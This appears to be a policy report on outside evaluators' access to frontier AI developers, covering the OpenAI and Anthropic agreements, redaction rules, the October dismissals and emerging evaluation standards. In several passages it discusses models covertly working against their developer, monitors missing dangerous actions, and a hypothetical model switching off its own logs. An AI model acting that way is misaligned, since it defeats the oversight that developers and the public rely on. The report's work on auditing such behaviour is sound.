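| OpenAI and Apollo: six people, four months | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Relevant code, training data and records; selected models and checkpoints; staff whom OpenAI selects |
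| OpenAI and METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is still under discussion | Checkpoints, training and evaluation records, and monitoring records from that run |
| OpenAI and Transluce: six weeks on site | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance |
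| OpenAI and Goodfire | Training runs, to monitor and debug them | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Anthropic and OpenAI differ mainly in what they let evaluators access by default. Anthropic's employees may share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, unless it falls into an excluded category. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists those categories as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Apollo's access to OpenAI covers only agreed claims, models and periods.

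A METR evaluator at Anthropic who hears about an odd training run can ask the engineer about it. An Apollo evaluator at OpenAI would first have to find out whether the run was within the agreed scope and whether OpenAI had authorised the engineer to talk.

#### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic is developing a three-tier scheme for evaluators, and METR is the only one in the top tier. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the current review. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, and has begun talks with Hugging Face.

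According to Infobae, Anthropic holds that evaluators of frontier models need expertise, independence, sufficient access and the freedom to publish without prior restrictions. Its own lowest tier does not give evaluators that freedom. Only METR's arrangement comes close to what Amodei promised, and Anthropic says the other partnerships are at an early stage.

The size of the team is another limit. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He argues that a team with employee-level access will have as much to read as an employee does, and will spend most of its time keeping up. He adds that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, who follow procedures established over decades.

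The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports his point about volume. Three researchers had six days on site in total, and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers.

#### OpenAI's four agreements

Apollo will check four claims, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes from OpenAI's announcement:

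- training did not give models an incentive for subversion;
- strong tests do not bring it out;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The claim about internal use is the hardest to check within the agreed limits, because Apollo would need evidence about every model OpenAI's staff used, for the whole time they used it. If Apollo examines three models over two months and finds nothing, its conclusion covers only those models and months.

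Apollo will have far more time than the evaluators in the summer pilot. If all six people work full time for four months, they will put in about 104 person-weeks, compared with six in the pilot. METR has more freedom than Apollo to choose its questions, but only within one training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

Transluce will review the tests that OpenAI runs on models after training. It also plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses the results when deciding whether to release a model. That study would bring Transluce's work closer to Amodei's idea of checking whether a company follows its own procedures, which none of the other three assessments covers in general.

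Goodfire's role is different, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to make models safer. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. Such help may improve a model more than an audit would, but it would not satisfy the open letter if it amounts to significant commercial business with the company being assessed. By contrast, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models.

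### Who controls what the public learns

Publication was a sticking point in the negotiations. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets. Anthropic later became more open in its talks, according to a person familiar with them. The resulting terms differ mainly in what evaluators may say about the parts a company removes.

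| Arrangement | What the evaluators may publish | What the company may remove | What the evaluators may say about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, METR and Redwood (summer pilot) | A broad summary; OpenAI received the full 61-page report | Sensitive information | They could not disclose the redactions independently |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limitations | Confidential information, including supporting evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
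| Anthropic and METR | Its assessments of risks, incidents and practices, with no veto by Anthropic | Information in narrow categories defined in advance | What kind of redactions Anthropic made and whether they were justified |

Suppose an evaluator concludes that a monitor misses a fifth of dangerous actions, and the company redacts the data behind that figure. Under terms like those of the summer pilot, the public might never learn that the data existed. Under Apollo's terms, readers would learn that evidence was missing and how much the conclusion depended on it. Under METR's terms with Anthropic, they could also learn that METR considered the redaction unjustified. An outsider could not check the figure in any of these cases, but the evaluator's objection would pressure the company to have a good reason for the redaction.

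OpenAI's promise not to remove findings simply because they are unfavourable is hard to enforce. A document can be both embarrassing and commercially sensitive, and Apollo can't tell which reason led OpenAI to withhold it. OpenAI can also withhold material from Apollo altogether because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, and the last could cover much of a developer's unpublished work. Anthropic's redactions are easier to check because METR can compare them with a narrow list of categories.

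#### Attestation of what staff say

Under its agreement, Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI provides a formal attestation or Apollo can establish the information independently.

For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a monitor was off for two weeks during training. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it found there. If it had no access to those records, it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions, but it could not report what the engineer had said.

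The rule has a reasonable purpose, because an engineer may be mistaken or have incomplete information. It also protects staff who might hesitate to talk if a casual remark could appear in a public report. But it gives OpenAI a say over the evidence most likely to be surprising. The rule would matter less if Apollo could search OpenAI's records freely, since it could then confirm most such remarks itself.

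### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Critics objected to the November terms almost immediately. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She also pointed out that "nobody has access to internal Slack", where staff discuss their work. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx thinks evaluators learn about their own blind spots through such conversations.

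Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, adds that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the evaluators' teams and sets different terms for each organisation. Mowshowitz lists former OpenAI safety researchers among those who find the conditions unacceptable. He welcomes the agreements as credible, valuable and voluntary work, but concludes that they do not meet Altman's commitment.

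OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase and says it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, told NPR that the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI said that assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Apollo describes the pilot as an ambitious first step towards broader rights of access and disclosure.

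In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI links the programme to the White House accord, under which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that the agreements satisfy the accord. He takes the silence about Altman's promise as a sign that OpenAI is retreating from it, though he hopes the pilot will lead to something stronger. An independent assessment does not have to involve employee-like access, so OpenAI could honour the accord and still fall short of what Altman said.

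OpenAI also has some reason to limit what evaluators see. Developers worry that evaluators could carry secrets to competitors, and METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Different terms for each evaluator can also make sense, since the four assessments differ. But these are weaker reasons for OpenAI to control which employees the evaluators may meet, since a list of forbidden subjects would protect most of the same secrets.

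### The October dismissals

A public dispute had already arisen over who may talk to evaluators. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI says the three researchers violated clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their public letter. The leaders denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns and repeated that OpenAI was committed to embedding outside assessors.

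According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI's security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their messages to that researcher to disappear.

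The researchers dispute this account and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and denies sharing the company's intellectual property. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he feared OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut off its relationship with METR.

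OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is correct. The fear about METR came only partly true, because OpenAI signed an agreement with it in November, though on narrower terms than METR wanted. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers also worried the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to disagree openly about safety. If the researchers are right, evaluators may learn less from OpenAI's staff even where the contract allows them to talk.

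Clear rules about what employees may share would protect both employees and their company. An engineer at Anthropic can check a topic against three excluded categories before talking to METR. A company with such a list could also show exactly which rule an employee had broken.

### What a definition could have settled

Some of this dispute came from undefined terms. Altman could have promised the same access as a named team for a stated number of months, and specified whether that included Slack. Critics could then have checked the November agreements against his promise. Instead, OpenAI offered "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers use and left people to argue about whether that was employee-like. "Deep access" is similarly vague. OpenAI used the phrase for the whole programme and Goodfire used it for its own part, while METR and Redwood had used "a deep level of access"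 for a summer pilot with escorts and locked-down devices.

The word "ongoing" was clearer. Access for six weeks or four months is not ongoing unless OpenAI renews it, so for now its agreements fall short of Amodei's wording on this point. They may also fall short of Altman's, depending on whether he was adopting all of Amodei's proposal or only the idea behind it.

Other disagreements would have remained under any definition. Anthropic defined its exclusions plainly, and one is still contentious. Under the open letter's proposal, evaluators could see a model's architecture, but Anthropic withholds it from METR because the risk of a leak is high. Yet architecture can be directly relevant to safety. The three dismissed researchers had warned inside OpenAI that new designs could make models harder to understand and control. An evaluator without access to the architecture might learn of such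 a change only from its effects.

The right to choose questions and witnesses is also a substantive issue. OpenAI wants to know in advance what evaluators will examine and whom they will meet, while the evaluators want to be able to follow up on unexpected findings. A contract can specify either arrangement precisely, but the parties have to agree on one first. They also have to agree on how to handle evidence that a company considers secret and an evaluator considers essential to its conclusion before a contract can specify it.

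Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes embedded evaluators as one of five principles for legislation. If legislators copied the phrase "employee-like access" into a law without defining it, a regulator or court would have to decide which employees' access it meant.

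## Who is writing shared terms and standards, and what have they agreed?

There is no standard definition of "employee-like access" for a legislator to copy. Standards bodies, government institutes, companies and evaluators have published many terms and rules for testing AI, but few cover what an evaluator may see or change. These groups agree more closely on how to run and record a test than on access. Nearly all of the terms and rules are voluntary.

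This gap affects the tests themselves. The nonprofit Fathom notes in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that an evaluator's access "ends up shaping the entire methodology". An evaluator can follow every rule on sampling and scoring and still lack the access needed to answer the question under study.

### Vocabularies

#### The EU-US list

The EU and the US published a joint list of 65 AI terms in 2023. They chose terms they considered essential to a risk-based approach to AI, but did not define "risk". The AI Act was still under negotiation, so the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council left out terms that lawmakers were defining, to avoid interfering. An annex lists 41 of these pending terms, including "risk", "risk control", "harm", "misuse", "incident" and "developer".

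The second edition, in 2024, added 13 terms, four of them from the pending list. For one of the new terms, "deep fake", the experts used the AI Act's definition. The Act also defines "risk", but the experts did not add that term.

The experts had invited comments on the first edition and received 34 contributions. Nobody commented on 24 of the 65 terms, which the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council took as evidence of an emerging consensus. That is weak evidence, because people may not comment on definitions they never use. The experts also set aside comments about pending terms such as "risk", so those comments had little chance of changing the list.

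Two entries sound relevant to evaluator access, but neither covers it. "Accessibility" means how well people with a wide range of needs and abilities can use a product. "Auditability" is closer, since it means that a system's algorithms, data and design processes can be assessed, but it doesn't give anyone permission to assess them. A developer could keep records that make its system highly auditable and still never admit an auditor.

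The definition adds that auditability does not necessarily require information about intellectual property to be "openly available". Few evaluators ask for that, but they do want to see such information in confidence. METR, for example, wants confidential access to the model architecture that Anthropic withholds, and the definition does not help resolve that dispute.

The list is not binding. The EU and the US wrote in the first edition that they were not aiming for complete harmonisation and that their legal systems might need different definitions. There appears to be no third edition.

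#### ISO/IEC 22989 and the academic proposals

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC develop AI standards through a joint subcommittee, SC 42, which dates from 2017 according to Davenport's *Natural Language Processing, Standardisation, and the EU AI Act*. ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, covers AI concepts and terminology. It is voluntary, though a contract or law can adopt its terms. Other vocabularies draw on it, including the EU-US list, which takes its definitions of "model training" and "supervised learning" from a draft.

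*An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard's roles for the organisations involved in AI. One of these is the "AI partner", which offers services such as system integration, data, evaluation or auditing. An independent evaluator therefore has the same role as a company that sells training data to the developer. The role describes the evaluator's work but not what the developer has to show them.

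Xia and colleagues also propose 12 terms, because specialists in AI, software engineering and governance use words such as "testing" and "assessment" differently. They define risk assessment as identifying and evaluating the likelihood and consequences of events that could lead to harm. They include it in evaluating a system but not in evaluating a model, which matches the distinction between capability and residual risk.

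The 12 terms in Xia and colleagues' paper do not include evaluator access. When they write about access, they mean the AI system's own access to tools. They call safeguards "guardrails" and distinguish those trained into the model from those outside it, but guardrails are not among the 12 terms either. The paper is an academic proposal with no formal status.

The engineering association IEEE also has a terminology project, the *Standard for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML) Terminology and Data Formats*, whose scope covers general AI terms and requirements for data formats.

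#### Four meanings of "evaluation"

These vocabularies and the guidance on methods use "evaluation" differently. The table compares four documents, including two from the work on methods described below.

| Document | What "evaluation" means | Could a review of documents count? |
|---|---|---|
| EU-US list | A systematic determination of how far something meets its criteria | Yes |
| Xia and colleagues | An assessment against specific criteria, with or without running the system | Yes |
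| NIST's outline | A determination of whether, or how far, something meets defined criteria, using a documented method | Yes |
| International network's guidance | A set of tasks presented to a model | No |

A developer that promises to commission "two independent evaluations" before a launch could keep that promise under the first three definitions by having two experts read its internal test reports. Under the network's definition, someone has to test the model, but two short multiple-choice benchmarks would be enough. The network acknowledges in a footnote that others call a single set of tasks a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the whole activity.

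### Methods

#### NIST's zero draft

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing a "zero draft" on testing, evaluation, verification and validation, a preliminary text that it writes with public input and then hands to the standards bodies. NIST's *Outline* (2025) was open for comment until 12 September 2025. Under the plan it describes, NIST would write the full draft, take more comments and submit the draft to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the US in SC 42. If INCITS/AI proposed the draft and SC 42 accepted it, the members of SC 42 would decide its final content. NIST expects to have no more influence at that stage than any other contributor. No ISO standard appears to have come out of this process yet.

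The outline treats evaluation as the general activity and separates three terms that people often confuse:

- Verification checks whether a product meets its specification.
- Validation checks whether it meets the needs of a particular use.
- Testing is one method of evaluation, which measures defined characteristics by a strict and repeatable procedure.

For example, a developer may specify that a filter must block at least 95 per cent of a fixed set of 1,000 harmful requests. An evaluator sends the requests and counts how many the filter blocks. If it blocks 960, the evaluator has verified that it meets the specification. But attackers can rephrase their requests, so the filter may still fail to protect the public. To validate the filter, the evaluator has to know who will use the product and what they might try.

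The outline comes closest to addressing evaluator access in its discussion of validation, which NIST says requires knowledge of the use case, the context and the organisation's requirements. An evaluator who receives only the filter and its specification can verify it but cannot properly validate it. NIST also notes that people along the supply chain know different things. The developer understands the model but may not know how other companies will use it, while the final user knows the use but not the model.

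NIST plans to define the four main terms, along with at least validity, reliability and measurement error. Its list does not include access, risk or safeguards, although it may add other terms. It does not intend to prescribe detailed methods, because it thinks the field is changing too quickly. The result would be a voluntary framework to help people choose a suitable kind of evaluation.

IEEE is developing another general method, which would score AI systems on trustworthiness, including their robustness and safety. The IEEE working group approved a first draft in April 2026.

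#### The international network's best practice

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the group of government AI institutes that had run the joint testing exercises, produced guidance for outside evaluators. Its *Best Practice* covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers. AISI says the network completed it around the time of a meeting in Seoul, and that agreement between the institutes should make evaluations easier to compare.

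The guidance covers only a small part of what evaluators of frontier models do. It excludes safeguard testing, propensity evaluations and human uplift studies, which are three of the four kinds of assessment on RUSI's list. It covers part of the fourth, dangerous capability assessment, but excludes tests of agents and tests that need specialist knowledge to judge a model's professional skill. The network chose automated evaluations because new evaluators are likely to start with them, and says it may cover other kinds later.

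Its advice on choosing prompts shows how detailed it is. Evaluators often try several prompts to get the best performance from a model. If they report the best score on the same questions they used to choose the prompt, part of that score is luck. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on 50 questions, and the model's true success rate is 50 per cent with every prompt. If the results are independent, the best of the 20 scores will average about 63 per cent.

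To avoid this, the network asks evaluators to divide the questions into three separate sets. They explore with a few questions, tune their prompts and settings on roughly 70 to 80 per cent of them, and use the remaining 20 to 30 per cent only for the final score. The final set may be small, however. With 200 questions, it might contain 50, and a score near 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The network therefore calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the number of questions usually matters more.

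Evaluators should also keep full logs and record the model version, the provider that served the model, and every relevant setting. The provider matters because companies can run the same model with different input limits or lower numerical precision, which can change what it can do. Evaluators of a closed model can learn some of these details only from the developer, but the guidance is addressed to evaluators and does not require developers to disclose anything.

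The guidance defines safeguards as technical measures that developers use to stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. Evaluators should record whether safeguards were on or off, explain why, and describe any attempts to get around them.

This definition is narrower than OpenAI's use of the word. It covers refusal training and filters, but it doesn't clearly cover a monitor that stops a model from attacking a website on its own initiative, because no user is trying to elicit the attack. It also excludes checkpoint encryption, which OpenAI lists among its safeguards. An evaluator could therefore follow the guidance and report "safeguards off" while a monitor was still running.

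The terminology section has no entry for access or risk. The network also leaves several questions open:

- Does a cheaper version of an evaluation, using less computing power, still count as good practice?
- Which steps should an evaluator with limited resources do first?
- How can anyone measure whether a model recognises a test if it does not mention this in its output?

The first two are pressing for evaluators who get only a few days with a model. They can't do everything the guidance recommends, and it doesn't specify which omissions would make the result unreliable. Preregistration, which the network describes as good practice, is a partial answer. Evaluators write down and approve their experiments, and draft their reports, before they receive the model. This leaves more of the access period for testing, provided the developer has told them in advance what access they will get.

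The guidance is voluntary and builds on a draft that NIST released for public comment. Its main strength is that institutes from nine countries and the EU produced it together.

### Conditions for evaluators

#### AEF-1

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard, covers the conditions under which evaluators work, including their access, independence and transparency. Its figure for access is 20 business days, and SecureBio had far less than that with Astra. In its later letter on embedded evaluators, the forum asks for more, including access like that of senior staff.

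Developers have no duty to follow AEF-1. If an evaluator refuses any job that falls short of the standard, the developer can hire another evaluator or skip the evaluation. The standard would have more force if most of the qualified evaluators jointly refused such jobs, or if a regulator treated it as evidence of what a proper evaluation requires.

Twenty business days is the closest thing to an agreed number for evaluator access. It appears in AEF-1, in the EU's Code of Practice and in AL1, the lowest level on the access scale by Charnock and colleagues. But AEF-1 applies it "often" and the Code applies it to "most" risks and methods, while AL1 makes it a fixed minimum. Charnock and colleagues also built their scale partly on the Code, so these are not three independent judgements.

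#### The Frontier Model Forum's report

Developers have described their own practice through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Its August 2025 report on third-party assessments sorts them by purpose (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). An assessor may confirm the developer's own work, test the model's safety with different methods, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks.

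The purpose affects what an assessor needs. The Frontier Model Forum describes three ways to confirm a developer's work:

| Type of review | What the assessor does | What the assessor needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | Runs the developer's tests again | A near-identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules | Costly, and results vary because models are partly random |
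| Methodology review | Judges whether the tests measure what they should | Test designs, scoring rules and statistical methods | Misses errors made while running the tests |
| Holistic review | Checks the reasoning from test results to safety claims | Risk analyses, test evidence and the criteria for decisions | Shows how safeguards should work, not how they perform |

A methodology reviewer could do useful work without querying the model, which would put their access below black-box level. That would not be a problem if the report claimed only that the test was well designed, but the developer would mislead readers by citing the review as evidence that the model was safe.

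Because the third purpose is extra expertise and staff, the forum's sense of "third-party assessors" includes biologists hired to help a developer build a test, as well as an independent group that tries to prove the developer's safety claims wrong. Readers may give both kinds of work the same credit if the developer announces only that "third parties assessed the model".

The report lets developers decide when and how deeply to engage assessors, based on what they consider most likely to produce useful results given the model, its intended use, the risk and the assessor's qualifications. Developers also judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. The forum describes what its members do or have considered, and says that prescribed standards "do not exist at this time". It planned another publication to relate its three purposes to established terms such as "verification" and "validation".

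#### OpenAI's guidance

OpenAI published guidance on third-party evaluations in 2026, arguing that a common approach would increase confidence in how companies assess their models. The guidance covers how to design tests that reflect real use, measure whether safeguards work and make findings reproducible, and what to document.

Advice of this kind can improve a test, and a developer knows better than anyone how its own model behaves. But OpenAI also sets some of those constraints, including how long evaluators have and which version of the model they see. Other developers don't have to follow its guidance. OpenAI's agreements with individual evaluators matter more in practice because they can give an evaluator an enforceable right to access.

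### Degrees of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit justifies rather than how much access auditors have. It defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need deep and secure access to non-public information.

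There are four levels:

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- AAL-2 involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader assessment of risks across the company.
- AAL-3 requires auditors to take still less for granted, and is not yet feasible.
- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It is not yet feasible either.

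Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for frontier AI generally, which they define to include models up to a year behind the state of the art. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

Despite their similar labels, AL1 to AL3 grade the access a developer gives an evaluator, while AAL-1 to AAL-4 grade how far others can trust the evaluator's conclusion. More access usually helps an auditor reach a higher assurance level but does not guarantee one.

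If a developer claims that its monitors ran throughout training, an evaluator at AL3 could not verify this by studying the finished model's activations and gradients, because they do not record when a monitor was on. An auditor seeking AAL-2 could ask for the monitoring records and interview the engineers. To reach AAL-4, the auditor would also have to rule out that the company had altered the records or coached its staff. An attestation from the company would be weak evidence at that level, because the auditor could not assume the company was honest.

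The scale also covers a wider range of risks than most access scales. Brundage and colleagues name four categories: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, failures of information security, and social effects such as addiction or encouragement of self-harm. They want auditors to examine the company as a whole, because a model can cause harm inside the company before its release.

Under one proposal, audit findings would state the assumptions they depend on and would lapse when those assumptions stopped being true. If a developer retrained a model or changed its filters a week after an audit, readers would know that the old conclusion no longer applied. This could be useful even to evaluators who never adopt the levels. The AL scale records what the evaluator received but not how long the result stays valid.

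The paper has 48 authors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, but most do not necessarily endorse every claim. It does not bind developers, and no official body certifies that an audit has reached a given level. Brundage and colleagues recommend creating an accreditation programme for auditors and a nonprofit body to oversee them, whose standards would need final government approval. Until something similar exists, what counts as an "AAL-2 audit" will depend on what the auditor and the company can persuade others to accept.

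### Harmonised standards in EU law

Harmonised standards can have a legal effect in the EU that none of the documents above has. These are European standards that a recognised standards body adopts at the Commission's request to support EU legislation. They are voluntary, but once the Commission has published a reference to one in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it get a "presumption of conformity". This means regulators must presume that those companies meet the legal requirements the standard covers, unless there is evidence to the contrary.

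Xia and colleagues call their 12 terms "harmonised terminology" because they combined definitions from several fields. The terms have no special status in EU law, despite the word "harmonised".

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting standards for the AI Act. Their draft on risk management defines risk as probability combined with severity. Another draft, *prEN 18286*, covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to make sure its products meet the rules. It has clauses on verification and validation, data management, monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents. An annex explains how it relates to other harmonised standards.

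These drafts support the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter with different duties. So even if the draft on quality management became a harmonised standard, following it in full would not create a presumption that a company had given evaluators enough access to a general-purpose model.

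CEN and CENELEC have also published a technical report on conformity assessment, the process of showing that a product meets its requirements. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) analyses gaps in that process and examines where AI creates special difficulties, for example in assessing software engineering or data quality. It too concentrates on AI systems, and as a technical report it sets no requirements.

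Until a harmonised standard for general-purpose models is available, the AI Act lets developers rely on the Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance, but only a harmonised standard gives them the presumption of conformity. The Commission could request such a standard. If it set out evaluator access in detail, developers that followed it would know much more clearly what access to give than they do under the Code, which calls only for "adequate access". The current draft standards do not include this detail, so finishing them will not settle how much access evaluators should get.

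The table compares how the main efforts treat access, risk and safeguards.

| Effort | Access | Risk | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council | Defines auditability, but not permission to audit | Left pending in the first edition and not added in the second | No entry |
| Xia and colleagues | Not defined | Risk assessment covers likelihood and consequences | Discussed as "guardrails", but not among the 12 terms |
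| NIST | Not among the planned terms, though validation requires knowledge of the use | Not among the planned terms | Not among the planned terms |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Not defined | Not defined | Defined; evaluators record whether they are on or off |
| AEF-1 | Often at least 20 business days | Not a main subject | Not a main subject |
| Frontier Model Forum | Depends on the purpose of the assessment | Developers judge whether residual risk is acceptable | Assessors may review or attack them |
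| Brundage and colleagues | Increases with the assurance sought | Four categories, across the whole company | Auditors check the company's claims about them |
| European drafts for the AI Act | Do not settle access to general-purpose models | Probability and severity of harm | Treated as risk control measures |

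## What would a shared standard have to specify, and what stands in the way?

The standards now in preparation cover little of what an evaluator may see or change. To close this gap, Hurel and colleagues propose in their RUSI report that developers, evaluators and policymakers use one scale of access levels, match access to the purpose of each evaluation, and coordinate their definitions across countries.

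### RUSI's three proposals

For the common scale, Hurel and colleagues suggest AL1 to AL3, the levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed, though they would accept another scale if the field preferred it. The parties would then adjust the access to the sensitivity, timing and scale of the test. Adopting the labels alone would achieve little, because RUSI's own table gives the levels different contents from the original proposal. A standard would have to adopt one numbered version of the contents, so that a contract could refer unambiguously to "AL2, 2027 edition".

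Matching access to a test's purpose would reduce arguments about what the test needs. An evaluator checking refusals would ask for the product as the public will get it, while one looking for sabotage might ask for training records. Hurel and colleagues offer their Access–Risk Matrix as an example of this matching, but it pairs types of access with security risks rather than test aims, so someone still has to write a list that links aims to access.

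The case for coordinating definitions is that the EU's Code, the UK institute's frameworks and other commitments are developing in parallel. Hurel and colleagues worry that "adequate access" will come to mean something different in each jurisdiction. An evaluator working for clients in Brussels and London might then have to run the same test twice.

They don't define adequate access, though they consider a single definition "challenging, but not impossible". Until there is one, evaluators could at least record the access they had in a form that others can compare.

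### A record that any evaluation could carry

*Audit Cards* (2025) is the closest existing template for such a record. Based on a survey of 28 earlier works, it proposes that evaluators report six kinds of context: the auditor's identity, the scope, the methodology, access to resources, the integrity of the process, and how others reviewed the work. It also proposes that they justify their choices and state their limitations and assumptions. All this could go into the system card that a developer already publishes.

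Evaluating a closed frontier model requires more detail about access, which other sources supply. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, tests pre-release snapshots that match the public version as closely as possible, including its tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. The stage of development also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier.

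How access is delivered affects whether the developer can record the evaluator's questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments.

Readers also need to know what access the evaluator did not get. Apollo's terms with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, let Apollo report the questions it couldn't assess. Finally, readers need to know which claim a result is meant to test. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* recommends asking what someone claims about a system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two.

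The record below combines these sources with several from earlier sections. No published standard appears to contain all ten entries in this form.

| Entry | What the evaluator writes down | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and stage | The checkpoint, its date, and any training still to come | SecureBio; Apollo Research |
| Safeguard state | Which safeguards were on, off or only observing | SecureBio; the international network's guidance |
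| Reading and changing | Which outputs and internals the evaluator could read, and which it could change | Hurel and colleagues |
| Information received | Documents, internal results and attestations | The AL1 to AL3 scale |
| Time and run limits | Business days, and the number of runs allowed and completed | AEF-1 and the EU's Code for days; the Commission's 2026 regulation for speed |
| Delivery | API, secure environment or developer's office, and who could log the queries | Isaac and colleagues |
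| Security controls | Logins, expiry dates and isolation of the test environment | Hurel and colleagues, with isolation added because of the 2026 incidents |
| Requests refused | What the evaluator asked for and did not get, with the developer's reasons | Apollo's terms, in Mowshowitz |
| Publication terms | Who could review, delay or redact the report, and what they removed | AI Evaluator Forum |
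| Claim | The exact statement that the test could support or undermine | Stanford HAI |

Filling in the record need not take much testing time, since the contract settles most of the entries in advance. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, for example, sets out what Transluce planned to assess, what it expected to publish and the conditions its staff would work under.

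### A worked example

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that writes software. The developer claims that the model turns off logging of its own actions without permission in fewer than 1 in 1,000 coding tasks. An outside evaluator tests this claim and completes the record.

| Entry | Hypothetical test |
|---|---|
| Model version and stage | Checkpoint 4, three weeks before release, with one more week of training planned |
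| Safeguard state | Refusal training on; filters and action monitor off |
| Reading and changing | Could read outputs and the raw chain of thought; could change the system prompt; no access to activations, no fine-tuning |
| Information received | System prompt, list of tools, summary of the developer's own sabotage tests |
| Time and run limits | 12 business days, 200 runs a day, 2,400 runs completed |
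| Delivery | Developer's API; the developer could log queries |
| Security controls | Named accounts with hardware keys, which expired on the last day; no internet connection, as the evaluator checked beforehand |
| Requests refused | 20 business days (launch date); read access to activations (security) |
| Publication terms | Developer could review for 10 business days and redact trade secrets; it removed nothing |
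| Claim | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 coding tasks lead the model to switch off its logs without permission |

The model leaves its logs on in all 2,400 runs. Without the record, the public might learn only that "an independent evaluator had black-box access and found no tampering". A regulator who has the record can work out how far the result supports the claim.

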